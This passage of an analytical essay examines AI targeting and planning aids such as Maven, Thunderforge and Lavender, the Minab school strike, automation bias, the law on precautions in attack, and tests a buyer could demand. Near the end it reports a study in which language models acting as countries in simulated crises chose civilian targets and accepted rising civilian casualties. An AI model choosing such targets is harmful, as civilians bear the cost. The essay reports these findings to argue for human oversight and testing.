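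This is option presentation, but each option is a way to strike one target. Choosing among them is more like choosing weapons in the Air Force's DASH-2 trial than planning a river crossing, which requires giving every battalion a task and a purpose. A commander could approve 1,000 well-matched strikes without anyone asking whether they form a plan. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, argues similarly in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to victory. He says leaders have confused such strikes with victory.

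Maven is spreading quickly. Infostart's *Már a mesterséges intelligenciát is hadrendbe állítja az amerikai hadsereg* (The US military is now putting AI into service too, 2026) reports that the deputy defence secretary wrote in March 2026 that integrating Maven was essential. An agreement of 1 October opened it to every Marine Corps command, after about 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer.

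Two headquarters that both use Maven may not see the same screen, because staff can build their own applications in it. Results from testing one unit's Maven screens may therefore be of little use in judging another's. DVIDS's *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (2026) reports on a five-day Army course in May that taught instructors to build such applications. One participant, a technical writer who leads a team producing operations orders, wants to automate those orders using his store of old ones. This is his own project, not a Maven feature.

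The published figures on Maven's performance are old. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. Maven's accuracy has probably improved since. Georgetown University researchers reported the same year that about 20 people in the corps, using Maven, had matched the output of the roughly 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison measures how many targets a small staff can process, not how many of those targets are correct.

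Thunderforge is closer to the planning aids in the earlier experiments. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes it as a prototype from Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril for joint planning and wargaming. It is supposed to take in large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and wargame courses of action automatically. The first users were to be the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, with people overseeing its work. The Pentagon announced these functions when it awarded the contract, so the announcement isn't evidence of how planners at either command use it now.

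Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page advertising an e-book, claims results from Thunderforge. Planning "36% faster", as in the title, would shorten a ten-day job to about 7.4 days, but the 36% cut in planning time promised in the text would shorten it to 6.4 days. The page gives no method, number of plans or measure of quality for either figure.

The Army's Next Generation Command and Control is meant to replace separate systems for manoeuvre, artillery, intelligence and supply with applications that share one set of data. In July 2025 the Army gave a team led by Anduril just under $100 million to build a prototype for the 4th Infantry Division. Public accounts from that year cover shared data and artillery missions more than generating COAs. In September 2025 an internal Army memo rated an early version as very high risk, because the Army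 couldn't control who saw which data or monitor what users did. The Army said it had since dealt with the problems. The memo concerned security, so it doesn't show whether officers plan better with the system.

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings to strike, and Lavender reportedly recommends people. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said an internal check had found it right about 90% of the time, and that they often spent some 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. If their account is accurate, up to about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and these checks would have caught few of them. The Israeli military disputed the account. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and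 said analysts must examine each target independently.

South Korean defence researchers have proposed a system that would generate whole plans, but they have not fielded it. Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, note that most countries keep their evaluations of such systems secret. Good tests may therefore exist that the public cannot read.

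### The strike on Minab

The most detailed account so far of officers using recommendations from a system like this comes from the 2026 war with Iran. On 28 February, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the dead at more than 150, at least 123 of them children. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November, so most of what follows comes from anonymous officials who described it.

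The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the database. Staff entered the old classification into Maven along with other potential targets, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day.

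The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports a New York Times finding that targeting officials used images about seven years old that did not show a school. That is hard to reconcile with commercial images from 2018, which already show painted walls and a football pitch. The officials' images may have been older or less clear than reported.

According to the officials, some staff at US Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected that. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and nothing shows its software was at fault, according to the company. If the officials are right, the staff made an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning as a sign that the intelligence had been checked.

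How far this was automation bias depends on what else the staff could see. The analyst's note was in a separate system. Recent satellite images existed, but no public account establishes whether the people approving the target had them on screen, or whether Maven displayed the date of the older images. A reviewer who approved the target after seeing that its image was from 2019 would have made a different mistake from one who saw only the label "Revolutionary Guard facility".

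Other causes also contributed. The order for an overwhelming first day left less time to finalise targets. With Maven, work on target lists took staff several minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

Restoring the team might not have been enough. If each specialist needed 30 minutes per site and worked eight hours a day, ten specialists would review 160 sites a day and need more than six days for a list of 1,000. One specialist would need about two months. Even the full team would have had to start early or pick out the riskiest sites, such as buildings in towns whose latest image was several years old. Software could do that sorting well if someone asked for it.

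Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with it told the Los Angeles Times that it has caught some anomalies. The function gives staff who already expected Maven to warn them more reason to expect it, but like any critiquing system, it may lead people to stop looking for problems it misses.

US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Nobody has published how many recommended targets officers rejected, how long they spent on each, or how often a rejection was right. The pace alone can't show whether approval had become a formality, because many people worked on the target lists in parallel and some of the targets had been in the databases for years.

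Evidence from other campaigns is thin. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the early use of AI in US targeting in Somalia reduced civilian harm. According to its headline, harm increased, but changes in the number of strikes or in the rules for approving them could also have caused an increase.

### Does Directive 3000.09 reach planning aids?

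Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select targets. Its 2023 version covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It excludes systems that are not weapons.

Software that drafts three plans for the river crossing therefore falls outside the directive. On the most natural reading, the directive also does not cover software that recommends a target to an officer, who then orders a separate aircraft to strike it. The boundary is less clear when the same software finds the target, ranks it and passes the coordinates to the weapon, because the directive lists finding and prioritising targets as functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions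 Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions.

For the weapons it covers, the directive requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and an interface that trained operators can readily understand and that gives clear feedback on the system's status. This interface standard applies to a missile's control panel but not to the screen that recommended the missile's target.

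The 2023 text may be out of date. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The memorandum came out in June 2026, so the deadline fell in September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

The same report describes the joint doctrine for choosing targets, which is more directly relevant to software like Maven. The Pentagon revised the doctrine in April 2026 but has not released it. It warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever automated tool they use. It also anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and says that future wars may require complete autonomy. The doctrine calls for clear ethical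 guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, nor does it explain how officers can recognise over-reliance in their own staff.

### What the commander still has to check

Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out the precautions an attacker must take. These duties fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", so both the staff officer who puts together the options and the commander who picks one have them. The US has not ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

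The treaty does not mention software, so the second column below is inferred from each duty. It uses an example from the river, in which the planning aid lists a barn in a village on the far bank as an ammunition store and recommends shelling it.

| Duty | What the screen would have to show | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify that the target is military | The source and date of the identification, the latest image, and any report that conflicts with it | The listing rests on one report from three years ago |
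| Choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible | Other ways to get the same result, with the harm expected from each | A guided weapon at night instead of a barrage at noon |
| Call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | The civilians likely to be present, how uncertain that estimate is, and separately what the strike would gain | About 30 villagers nearby; the guns on the hill have other ammunition |
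| Cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive | News that arrives after approval, and a way to stop in time | Scouts see families sheltering in the barn |

The third duty is another argument against a single score. The law doesn't specify how much military advantage justifies a given loss of civilian life, so the commander has to see both to make that judgement herself.

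These duties apply to attacks, which in law means acts of violence against the enemy, so they don't cover the march to the river. But Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians in military operations generally, so a commander who plans to send tanks through a crowded town at noon needs to consider the people who live there.

"Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, and lawyers judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. Good software raises that standard. A commander under fire may have to skip comparing a target with last month's satellite image if it takes a day, but she will find it hard to argue that the check was not feasible if it takes one click.

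United Nations investigators applied this test to Minab and concluded that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. They concluded that the failure "went beyond negligence" and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon declined to comment on their report. The US chose when to start the war, which counts against it because much of the time pressure at Minab came from its own timetable. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado, by contrast, had about a minute because of what they believed was flying at them.

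The treaty also requires an attacker who is unsure whether a school or a house is civilian to presume that it is. That rule protects people only if someone feels doubt. A target list hides the doubt from the commander if it shows a seven-year-old guess with the same symbol as a sighting confirmed that morning. A planning aid can do this even if it complies with every rule about human approval.

### Speed and human judgement

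The Pentagon argues that commanders can have both speed and human judgement. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, promises commanders faster access to better information, with human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. Palantir says that people designate and approve all targets.

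The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, has called for bans on some autonomous weapons but not on decision-support software. In its papers, it accepts that this software could help armed forces learn more about where civilians are. But it worries that speed, outputs that users can't question and automation bias will leave a person approving attacks without making the judgements that the law requires of humans. It therefore wants the software to support those judgements, not replace them, even if that slows decisions down.

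Some legal scholars doubt that human approval is a dependable safeguard in any field. Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without deciding what that person should do or whether they can do it. The combination can then fail in ways that neither the person nor the machine would alone. US doctrine is open to this criticism because it makes the commander responsible for everything without guaranteeing the time or information to check anything. Feldstein says that operators now have "exceedingly small" windows for reviewing targets.

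Serving officers reply that slow decisions also kill people. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said AI cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A crew flying towards a missile battery could be dead within 20 minutes. Brennan supports using the technology but insists that analysts must know when to question its recommendations.

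More time does not guarantee a better decision either. In August 2021 a US drone crew followed a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a strike that killed ten civilians, because the people watching had misidentified the driver. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies current practice can lead to the same error faster.

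The reply is strongest for warnings. If a threat warning is wrong, the crew usually loses a little time on a detour, while a wrong strike can't be undone. A mobile launcher may fire during a half-hour check, but a building that has stood for years will still be there afterward, so a staff could set the length of each review by how soon the target might move or shoot. Surprise is the best argument against this, since delaying the whole first day might have given Iran time to act, but it doesn't explain why nobody looked at the fixed sites in the months before.

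### What a buyer could demand before fielding

A defence ministry could require an independent tester to run a planted-error experiment, like the one suggested earlier for CADET, before it fields a planning aid. Officers would work to the real timetable. For software like Maven, the planted errors would include outdated classifications in a target list.

Such a test has to be fairly large. If officers catch all 30 planted errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. To lower that limit to 1%, they would have to catch about 300 out of 300. In a list of 1,000 targets with 20 out of date, officers who missed 9.5% of errors would let about two through. These figures would not cover kinds of errors that the testers never thought to plant.

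The buyer could also time how long an officer takes to open the evidence behind a recommendation. If that is longer than the procedure allows, the buyer could reject the aid without running an experiment. Some targeting experts suggest another inexpensive requirement, that the system automatically compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

Tests of the model alone are easier to run but narrower. Drinkall had three language models act as countries in 90 simulated crises and counted how often they chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 averaged 3.47 such choices per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average number of civilian casualties the models would accept per strike rose from 16.5 early in a crisis to 27.7 late in it. These were general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025, with no military adaptation and no human to overrule them,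 so the figures don't describe Maven or Thunderforge. But the difference between models is a reason to repeat the tests whenever a supplier changes the model. In April 2026 Maven used Anthropic's Claude to give answers in ordinary language, and the Pentagon was already looking for a replacement for Claude.

No published rule appears to require an army to test a planning aid with planted errors before fielding it. The test requirements in Directive 3000.09 apply only to weapons. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) covers AI throughout the armed forces and tells projects to consider how people will work with it, but it sets no minimum for how much wrong advice users must catch.

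Ministries could also require checks after a system is fielded. Lewis thinks the largest risk is that nobody assesses the results of operations involving AI, in which case nobody can say whether the tools make things better or worse. Logging each recommendation, what the screen showed, what the officer decided and what the strike hit would take little extra work, since the software already handles most of that data. Lewis adds that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them.
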